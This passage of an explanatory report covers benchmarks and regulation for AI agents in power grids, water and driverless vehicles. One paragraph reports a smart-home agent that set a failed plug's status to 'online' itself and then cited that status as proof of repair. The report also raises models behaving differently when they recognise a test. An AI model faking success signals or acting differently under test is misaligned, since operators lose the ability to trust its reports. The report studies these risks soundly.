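Finding dangerous double outages suits an agent because a large grid has too many pairs to check them all. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a 39-bus grid with 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could check 80 pairs with the DC approximation and had to report the 20 worst. GPT-5.5 found 30% of them on average, compared with 8% for random choice. A simple rule, which checked the pairs whose lines were most heavily loaded before the outages, found 52%. GPT-5.5 had a tool that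 ranked pairs this way, so it could have matched the rule by checking the first 80. None of the four language models tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for adjusting the generators.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different problem, power-flow calculations that fail to converge. In these cases, demand in part of the grid has grown until the generators can't supply enough reactive power. An agent can make up to ten small moves to adjust generator voltages, switch equipment that supplies or absorbs reactive power, and change transformer settings. The table shows results for four of the seven models, as the share of 46 cases each one solved on an 89-bus grid.

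| Model | No tools or feedback | One agent with tools | Three cooperating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |

Access to tools and feedback mattered more than the choice among the three strongest models. DeepSeek V3.2 did worst in the most elaborate setup, apparently because it often failed to return its final move in the required format, a fault that a test without tools would not have revealed.

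The perfect scores need qualification. One tool tries up to 12 moves in the simulator and ranks them, and its description includes instructions for the agent to call it first and propose the top candidate. Mansutti and colleagues compared only language-model setups, so it isn't clear how well a short script that always took the top move would have done. A case also counts as solved when the calculation converges within the generators' limits, even if some voltages are still outside their normal range. Like the surrogate benchmarks, *RestoreBench* leaves out cases that have no acceptable solution. Even with 46 successes out of 46, the failure rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 6% by the 3/n rule.

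*FLARE* is closer to the work of a control room, because its agents rely on sensor readings, customer calls and fault indicators that may be missing or wrong. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary score each run by its regret:

regret = (C − C*) / (C₀ − C*).

Here C is the cost of the outage under the agent's plan, C* is the cost of the best plan that a search program found, and C₀ is the cost of doing nothing. The result is limited to between 0 and 1. All five models had a median regret of 0, so they matched the best known plan in at least half their runs. In the worst 5% of runs, though, every model had a regret of at least 0.81, and two models did no better than doing nothing. The average regret, between 0.08 and 0.15, does not show this difference between typical runs and the worst ones.

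A separate power-flow check screened the agents' actions before they reached the switches. It blocked 15,706 actions, and replays showed that 96.4% of them would have caused a physical violation, most often an overload. No unsafe action went through, but that was because of the check, not the agents. Two conventional methods also beat the best language model when the reports were noisy, with average regrets of 0.054 and 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the language model.

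In its "stale" setting, *FLARE* labels the sensor readings as 45 minutes old but gives the agents current values. The agents therefore never had to act on out-of-date readings, which are a common problem after a storm.

Many of these models are already out of date. *FLARE* used Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Small 3.1, small models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol within months, and by the end of September 2026 newer versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were out. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. However, the setup has affected results across several generations of models, and operators would have to measure its effect again for each new one.

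### Small changes to the instructions

*FLARE* also tested the same cases with different instructions. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary removed the explanation of how to restore power and left only the format of the allowed commands. Average regret rose by 0.67 for the smallest Qwen model but fell by 0.05 for Llama. An instruction that helps one model can make another perform worse, so an operator who replaces the model should test the instructions again.

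Better instructions can also improve one result while worsening another. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested nine models on managing a simulated house before, during and after a power cut. The house is much simpler than a control room, but the agent similarly has to ration stored energy, protect critical equipment and restore everything afterwards. Software rewrote the agents' instructions using 38 other simulated homes, and the researchers compared the old and new versions in 405 matched pairs of runs.

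With the new instructions, the agent using Qwen 3.8 ended the power cut with an average of 28% of the car battery left, up from 20%. But it met 62% of critical demand, such as medical devices and heating, down from 84%. Five other models showed the same trade-off. The new instructions also included a rule against charging the car while it powers the house. One agent kept applying that rule after the power came back and left the car uncharged.

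Another agent found that a television plug had not reconnected. It sent a message that set the plug's status to "online", then took that status as proof that the repair had worked. A test that relied on the status display would have recorded a success. Testers should therefore check the equipment through a channel that the agent can't write to. Trashchenkov similarly runs agents where they have no direct access to the program that marks their answers.

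### Different answers to the same question

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same agent can solve a case in one run and fail it in the next. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in ten runs, but the chance that it succeeds in all ten is only 35%. A control room that acts on each answer needs to know the chance that all runs succeed, while the chance of at least one success is enough for a programmer who can discard bad attempts.

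If testers run each case only once, a score of 90% could come from an agent that always fails the same tenth of the cases, or from one that has a 10% chance of failing any case. The operator could identify the cases the first agent fails and keep it away from them, but couldn't safely leave any case to the second agent.

Most of the grid studies don't show whether results vary by chance or because conditions changed. Mansutti and colleagues ran each configuration once, at a total cost of about $978 in model fees, so ten runs of each would cost nearly $10,000. The share of dangerous outages that GPT-5.5 found had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across eight versions of the 39-bus grid, compared with 2 points for the simple loading rule. With one run per version, GPT-5.5's larger spread could reflect either chance or sensitivity to small changes in demand. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez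 used 15 runs per setting, but each run started with a different battery charge and different faults.

If an agent keeps notes between runs, repeated runs are also no longer independent. *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei and Yang, 2026) used language models to adjust a conventional traffic-signal controller during unexpected incidents. When an ambulance needed priority in very heavy traffic, the delay with ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, was 71.0 seconds the first time the system handled the incident and 6.3 seconds the second time. The first figure matters more for a rare emergency, so testers should clear the agent's memory between runs or report first encounters separately.

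As with other software, an update means counting clean runs from zero again, and Trashchenkov warns that both models and harnesses change often.

### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Grid researchers have published the standard test grids, along with many solved examples, for decades. A language model may have read them in training, so a good score could partly reflect memory. Trashchenkov guards against this with a program that uses a secret starting value to generate new numbers for each problem. All three agents he compared this way did at least as well on the private versions as on the public ones, averaging 0.97 to 1.00 on the private versions and 0.95 to 0.97 on the public ones. If they had relied on memorised answers, they would have scored higher on the public versions.

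That is reassuring about this benchmark in June 2026, but the public problems were new and had little time to leak. The private versions also keep the structure of the public ones, so a model that had memorised a standard procedure would do well on both. To test whether a model can adapt the procedure, developers would have to change the problem itself, for example by adding a local rule that makes the textbook answer wrong.

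The answer key can be wrong too. On one private problem, all three agents named the same faulted section of line, and the marking program rejected their answer. Trashchenkov found that the program was wrong because it modelled the fault indicators incorrectly. The reference solution had come from the same code, so the benchmark's own checks had missed the error. When every agent fails a problem in the same way, testers should check the problem before concluding that the agents are wrong.

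A model might also behave more carefully when it recognises a test, which would make its results too optimistic. None of the infrastructure studies measured this effect. As a precaution, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez simulated the power cut through the messaging system that real smart homes use, so that the logs wouldn't reveal the experiment. They didn't compare this with an openly artificial version, so their results don't show whether the precaution made a difference.

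Operators could make that comparison themselves by running each case twice, once with realistic names, times and message formats and once labelled as a standard test grid, then counting the risky actions in each version. A clear difference would be a reason to distrust the labelled tests. If there were no difference, the agent might still have recognised both versions as tests.

Shadow mode tests any controller only partially, and it has a further weakness for agents. If an agent orders a switch to open and the next reading shows it still closed, the agent has evidence that its commands have no effect. Its later steps then respond to a failed command rather than to the change it ordered, so testers can usefully compare only its first proposed action with what the staff did.

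## What evidence is needed to approve a system

Simulator runs, detector scores and shadow-mode logs each cover only part of a system's behaviour, so whoever decides whether to switch it on has to consider all of them. A water company can approve a new AI pump controller for mild weather only, put fixed limits on its commands, or require new approval after each retraining. It can also keep the old pump rules, which have their own risks.

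Whoever approves a system has to judge from test results how it will behave in use. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail support that judgment with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has four parts. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the pressure at every hydrant will stay above 1.5 bar". Evidence is what people have measured, calculated or observed. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are what that reasoning relies on without proof. If a controller handles all 20 simulated pipe bursts in a test, the result supports a claim about real bursts only on the assumption that the simulated pressures are accurate.

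Developers split a large claim into smaller ones until they have direct evidence for each. For the pump controller, the top claim might be that it will let the pressure fall below 1.5 bar no more than once in 1,000 years. The table outlines the rest of this breakdown.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The controller keeps the pressure up in the conditions that the tests cover | Simulated years without a failure, hardware tests, shadow mode | The simulator is accurate at low pressure |
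| 2. In all other conditions, a detector hands over control in time | Share of withheld events that it caught, and how quickly | Real surprises are no harder to recognise than the withheld events |
| 3. The old pump rules keep the pressure up after a handover | Past records, forced handovers | The event has not also disabled the pumps or sensors |
| 4. The controller and the network are still the ones the developers tested | Version records, regular checks on demand and sensors | Staff notice the changes that matter |

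Untested conditions affect the second claim. Suppose the city faces an untested condition once every 20 years on average, and the detector misses 5% of these conditions. The AI will then be in control during an untested condition once every 400 years on average. If it fails every time, these failures alone will occur at two and a half times the allowed rate.

To meet the target, the detector could miss at most 2% of unfamiliar events, even with a perfect fallback and no failures in tested conditions. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 150 such events in a row without a miss, and the test would include only events the developers had thought of. The once-in-20-years figure is also an estimate, and probably the weakest number in the argument, so a reviewer with limited time should check it first.

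People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the work behind it had suffered from a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. People can easily make the same mistake about a pump controller with a clean record. One defence is to have an independent reviewer look for conditions that would make each claim in the safety case false, and to record the ones that nobody could rule out.

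### UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case but sets no test mileage, accident rate or list of manoeuvres that a car must perform. UL, an American standards organisation, first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman led the drafting.

The standard has long lists of topics for the safety case to address, including weather, road users who behave oddly, sensor faults, maintenance and the data used for machine learning. Some topics are mandatory, and developers may leave out others if they explain why. The lists let a new company learn from other companies' accidents, but they can't include a hazard that nobody in the industry has met or imagined.

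UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which tie a claim to something the developer can measure while the system is in use. For a robotaxi fleet, one claim might be that 99% of requests for remote confirmation are answered within 30 seconds. If the measured share falls to 95%, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to change the system or the safety argument. Such an indicator could have given a warning in San Francisco, but only if earlier, smaller outages had slowed the answers.

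Under UL 4600, an independent assessor checks whether the safety case is complete and supported by its evidence. The developer still chooses the thresholds, so two vehicles can both meet the standard and have different levels of risk. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### The EU AI Act and infrastructure

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI meant to serve as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Two of the Act's articles are most relevant to testing.

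Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health and safety and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so a provider could choose a maximum average error, which the system could meet despite large errors on the coldest days, or a maximum error in each of ten named emergencies.

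Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its environment. Providers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. The article doesn't use the term "out-of-distribution" or require a test on conditions withheld from training, although a provider would find it hard to show robustness without such a test. Providers of the infrastructure systems in Annex III assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

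These duties don't apply yet. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to move their start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports the official reasons as late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new date is fixed, so the duties will start then even if the standards are late again.

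Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A water company that installs a pump controller in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. It is less clear whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change. Retraining can be significant for safety, since it may change how the controller responds to rare conditions that nobody then retests.

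### Which systems the Act covers

Whether these requirements apply depends on the definition of a safety component. Under the 2026 amendment, AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A pump controller bought to save electricity still seems to count as a safety component, because its failure could leave a water tower empty, which can let dirty groundwater into the mains.

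The Commission's draft guidelines, which went out for consultation before the amendment became law, are narrower. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), an AI system is high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the government has designated its operator as a critical entity. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in a large city but unregulated in a neighbouring small town whose operator has not been designated.

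The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft, lists AI that senses water pressure or adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. It excludes demand forecasting for electricity grids because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in this tool could affect grid stability and lead to supply problems, but considers the link between the tool and the harm indirect.

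That reasoning is hard to reconcile with how forecasts cause trouble. If a forecaster predicts demand 15% too low on the coldest morning of the year, the operator may have too few generators running, even though the forecaster doesn't open any switch. No separate safety function can then start a generator in time if it needs eight hours to warm up. The best argument for the exclusion is that operators also hold reserves for forecast errors. That argument holds if they sized the reserves for severe cold rather than for the forecaster's average error.

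The examples are also inconsistent about systems that advise people. Software that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdown is in scope, but similar software is out of scope if a human operator checks its findings. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, interprets the draft to mean that human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of scope. The final guidelines will need to settle this, since most AI in control rooms advises people.

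### Approval of vehicles

In Europe, an authority must approve a car's design before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. The AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to type-approval rules, so its Articles 9 and 15 don't apply to them directly. But the 2026 amendment lets member states allow road tests that check an AI system against the Act's requirements, under a plan agreed with the national authority.

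In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and continue to monitor and report performance after release.

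The rules exist in two versions under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 (UNECE, 2026) belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The other version belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition. Members of that agreement may write the rules into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving. EU vehicle law incorporates UN regulations under the 1958 agreement, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025).

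Reports differ on when the rules start. UN News gave a date roughly one month after adoption, but François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted them, expected January 2027 in an AFP interview carried by CTV News.

Both versions rely on a safety case. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said at a session in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to UNECE's summary in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the rules set no single performance metric.

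This makes sense for rare conditions, because manufacturers would design for any fixed list of tests. But it makes the approving authority's job harder, because officials have to judge whether 5,000 simulated scenarios represent a city well enough, which is more difficult than seeing whether a car stopped before a dummy. A June proposal in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) would help by requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Detailed advice on evidence was still in draft when the forum voted. The term "competent human driver" also needs interpretation, since a competent driver who has never driven through floodwater may do it badly.

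### American rules and guidance

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can act afterwards through recalls. For AI in power and water systems, there is mostly advice rather than binding rules.

In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a guide to trustworthy AI in infrastructure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They describe monitoring systems that watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity", optimisers that degrade gracefully and alert a supervisor, and robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers. The monitoring systems resemble detectors for out-of-distribution conditions. They promise support for rigorous testing but don't specify how an operator would verify a region of validity or how large an error is acceptable inside it. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* lists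 the concept note but no later draft of the guide. NIST is also revising the general framework, which the guide will extend.

CISA's guidance on operational technology, which advises keeping a human in the loop and being able to revert to manual control, is also voluntary. The reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) become mandatory once federal regulators approve them, and power companies that don't comply face penalties. These standards cover how the grid must perform, for instance after the loss of a single component, but not how to test a learned model. An operator is still responsible if an unsafe plan recommended by its AI causes an overload, so it has a reason to test the AI, but the standards don't specify how much testing is enough.

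The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, is trying to supply that detail. T&D World reports that its SAFERai.power initiative will produce a framework of failure modes, autonomy levels and guardrails, templates for vendors and utilities to document risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. Evaluations will be stricter for some uses than for others. The more than 25 founding members include NERC, several grid operators, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Common templates would make vendors' evidence easier to compare. They could also lead every utility to leave out the same scenarios, so each utility would still have to add scenarios of its own.

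| Document | Binding | What it asks about unfamiliar conditions | Numerical thresholds for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes, for infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | Resilience to faults and inconsistencies | The provider sets them |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, where countries apply it | Credible tests and a safety case | Relies little on fixed pass marks |
| NERC standards | Yes | The grid must withstand specified outages | None, only limits for the grid |
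| UL 4600 | No | A safety case covering listed hazards, and monitoring for surprises | The developer sets them |
| CISA guidance | No | Watch for model drift, keep manual control | None |
| NIST concept note | No | Monitor for changes outside verified conditions | None |
| SAFERai.power | No | Failure modes and guardrails, still in development | None announced |

None of these sets a minimum score for performance in conditions the system was not trained on. A single minimum for all systems would make little sense, because a 10% error can be harmless in a leak alarm but dangerous in a power line flow estimate. But a rule could require developers to withhold named conditions from training, test the system on them, and report and justify the worst result. Otherwise, a developer can comply by reporting a good average, even if the system performs badly in some conditions.

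### Demonstrating safety before release

Rule-makers and regulators disagree about how much an operator should know before switching a system on. One view is that the developer should demonstrate safety first. EU and UN rules both start from this view, although the UN rules add monitoring afterwards. One reason for it is that people who drink the water or cross the road haven't agreed to take part in a trial. Another is that a regulator has the most influence before release, when refusing approval delays the developer but doesn't deprive a city of a service it depends on.

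An event that would occur in few trials is a hard case for this view and for the alternatives. Suppose that once in 50 years, on average, the pumping station loses power for six hours during extreme heat. Developers can and should simulate this before release, because both the power loss and the heat are foreseeable. They might find that the AI had let the tower run low that afternoon to save money and that the taps run dry by nine in the evening.

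The method works only for events that someone has written down, and only if the simulator models low pressure correctly. A regulator who required statistical proof, which would take 3,000 failure-free years, would in effect ban the controller. The regulator would also have to justify keeping the old pump rules, which nobody tested that way.

### Releasing in stages

Waymo's expansion from Phoenix to other cities is the best-known example of releasing a system in stages, with monitoring and the power to withdraw it. Kalra and Paddock, who calculated the impossibly high test mileages, also favoured rules that change as experience accumulates. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the new UN rules the start of an evolving framework.

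The case for approving a system in stages is strong when it already outperforms human operators in ordinary conditions. By Waymo's own count, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If that count is right, waiting another year for evidence about rare events would mean several hundred more injury crashes.

A two-year rollout of the pump controller has about a 4% chance of encountering the power cut in extreme heat (1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04). In the other 96% of cases, every stage goes well and the event comes after the controller is running everywhere. Withdrawing the controller after the event would not refill the water tower. Fleets can also grow faster than the evidence about them. The International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025 and forecasts 700,000 to three million worldwide by 2035, according to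 CTV News. On that forecast, a rare storm in 2035 would affect a fleet at least 87 times larger than the one that produced today's evidence.

Monitoring can still help if it measures exposure as well as failures. Every evening, the water company could calculate how long the tower would last if the power failed then. If the old rules left seven hours of water and the AI leaves three, the company has found the danger before a power cut. This check again works only if someone has thought of power cuts. Staging the rollout by region also makes sense, so that one heatwave can't hit every site that uses the controller.

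The power to withdraw can weaken over time. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course. They compare today's adoption of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. Their proposals for federal and state governments and businesses use established ways to reduce the risks of new technology, and they want them in place now, before changes become prohibitively costly. The argument is persuasive for a control room that stops training people to run the network by hand, but less so for a forecasting tool that an operator can replace in an afternoon.

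Governments would also need to know how much infrastructure had come to depend on AI. RAND Europe found no widely adopted way to monitor how AI affects its resilience. RAND Europe's project with the AI Security Institute aims to track exposure to AI, the sources of fragility and how well operators could cope. High scores for exposure and fragility, with a low score for ability to cope, would suggest that governments could no longer use their power of withdrawal in practice.

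### Confining AI to what a fallback can bound

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI built for uncertainty that statistics can represent struggles with cascading failures and crises that exceed its training assumptions. It therefore recommends "bounded autonomy" and proposes four modes of oversight, matched to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences. Zhao and colleagues' suggestion to base confidence in a self-driving car on simple, verifiable subsystems fits this approach.

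For the pump controller, a separate device could enforce a minimum water level. In the earlier burst example, the tower had to supply 50 litres a second and its level fell by 0.9 metres an hour. If a six-hour power cut causes the same shortfall, the tower needs 5.4 metres of water above the minimum safe level. The device would start the pumps whenever the level approached that reserve, regardless of the AI's commands. In a tower with 8 metres of usable depth, the AI could then use only the top 2.6 metres to shift pumping to cheaper hours.

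The reserve protects the city without a detector or any tests of the AI in extreme heat, because the water is already in the tower when the power fails and the pumps stop. Holding the reserve reduces the company's savings every day. If too little benefit remains, that is a reason not to buy the controller.

The protection still depends on how large an emergency the engineers planned for. If record heat raises the shortfall to 75 litres a second, the water level falls by 1.35 metres an hour and the reserve lasts four hours instead of six. But an assumption about the size of an emergency is much easier to check than one about a neural network's response to heat. An engineer can calculate the reserve by hand for several levels of demand, and the fire service can object if the figures leave out its hydrants.

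Some functions have no fallback that limits harm as well. A self-driving car can stop when it can't interpret a situation, which is fairly safe for one car on a quiet street. But in San Francisco, stopped cars delayed an ambulance and the first fire crew to reach the substation. A fleet operator would have to verify what happens when hundreds of cars stop at once, which requires the same simulations and exercises that the fallback was supposed to make less necessary.
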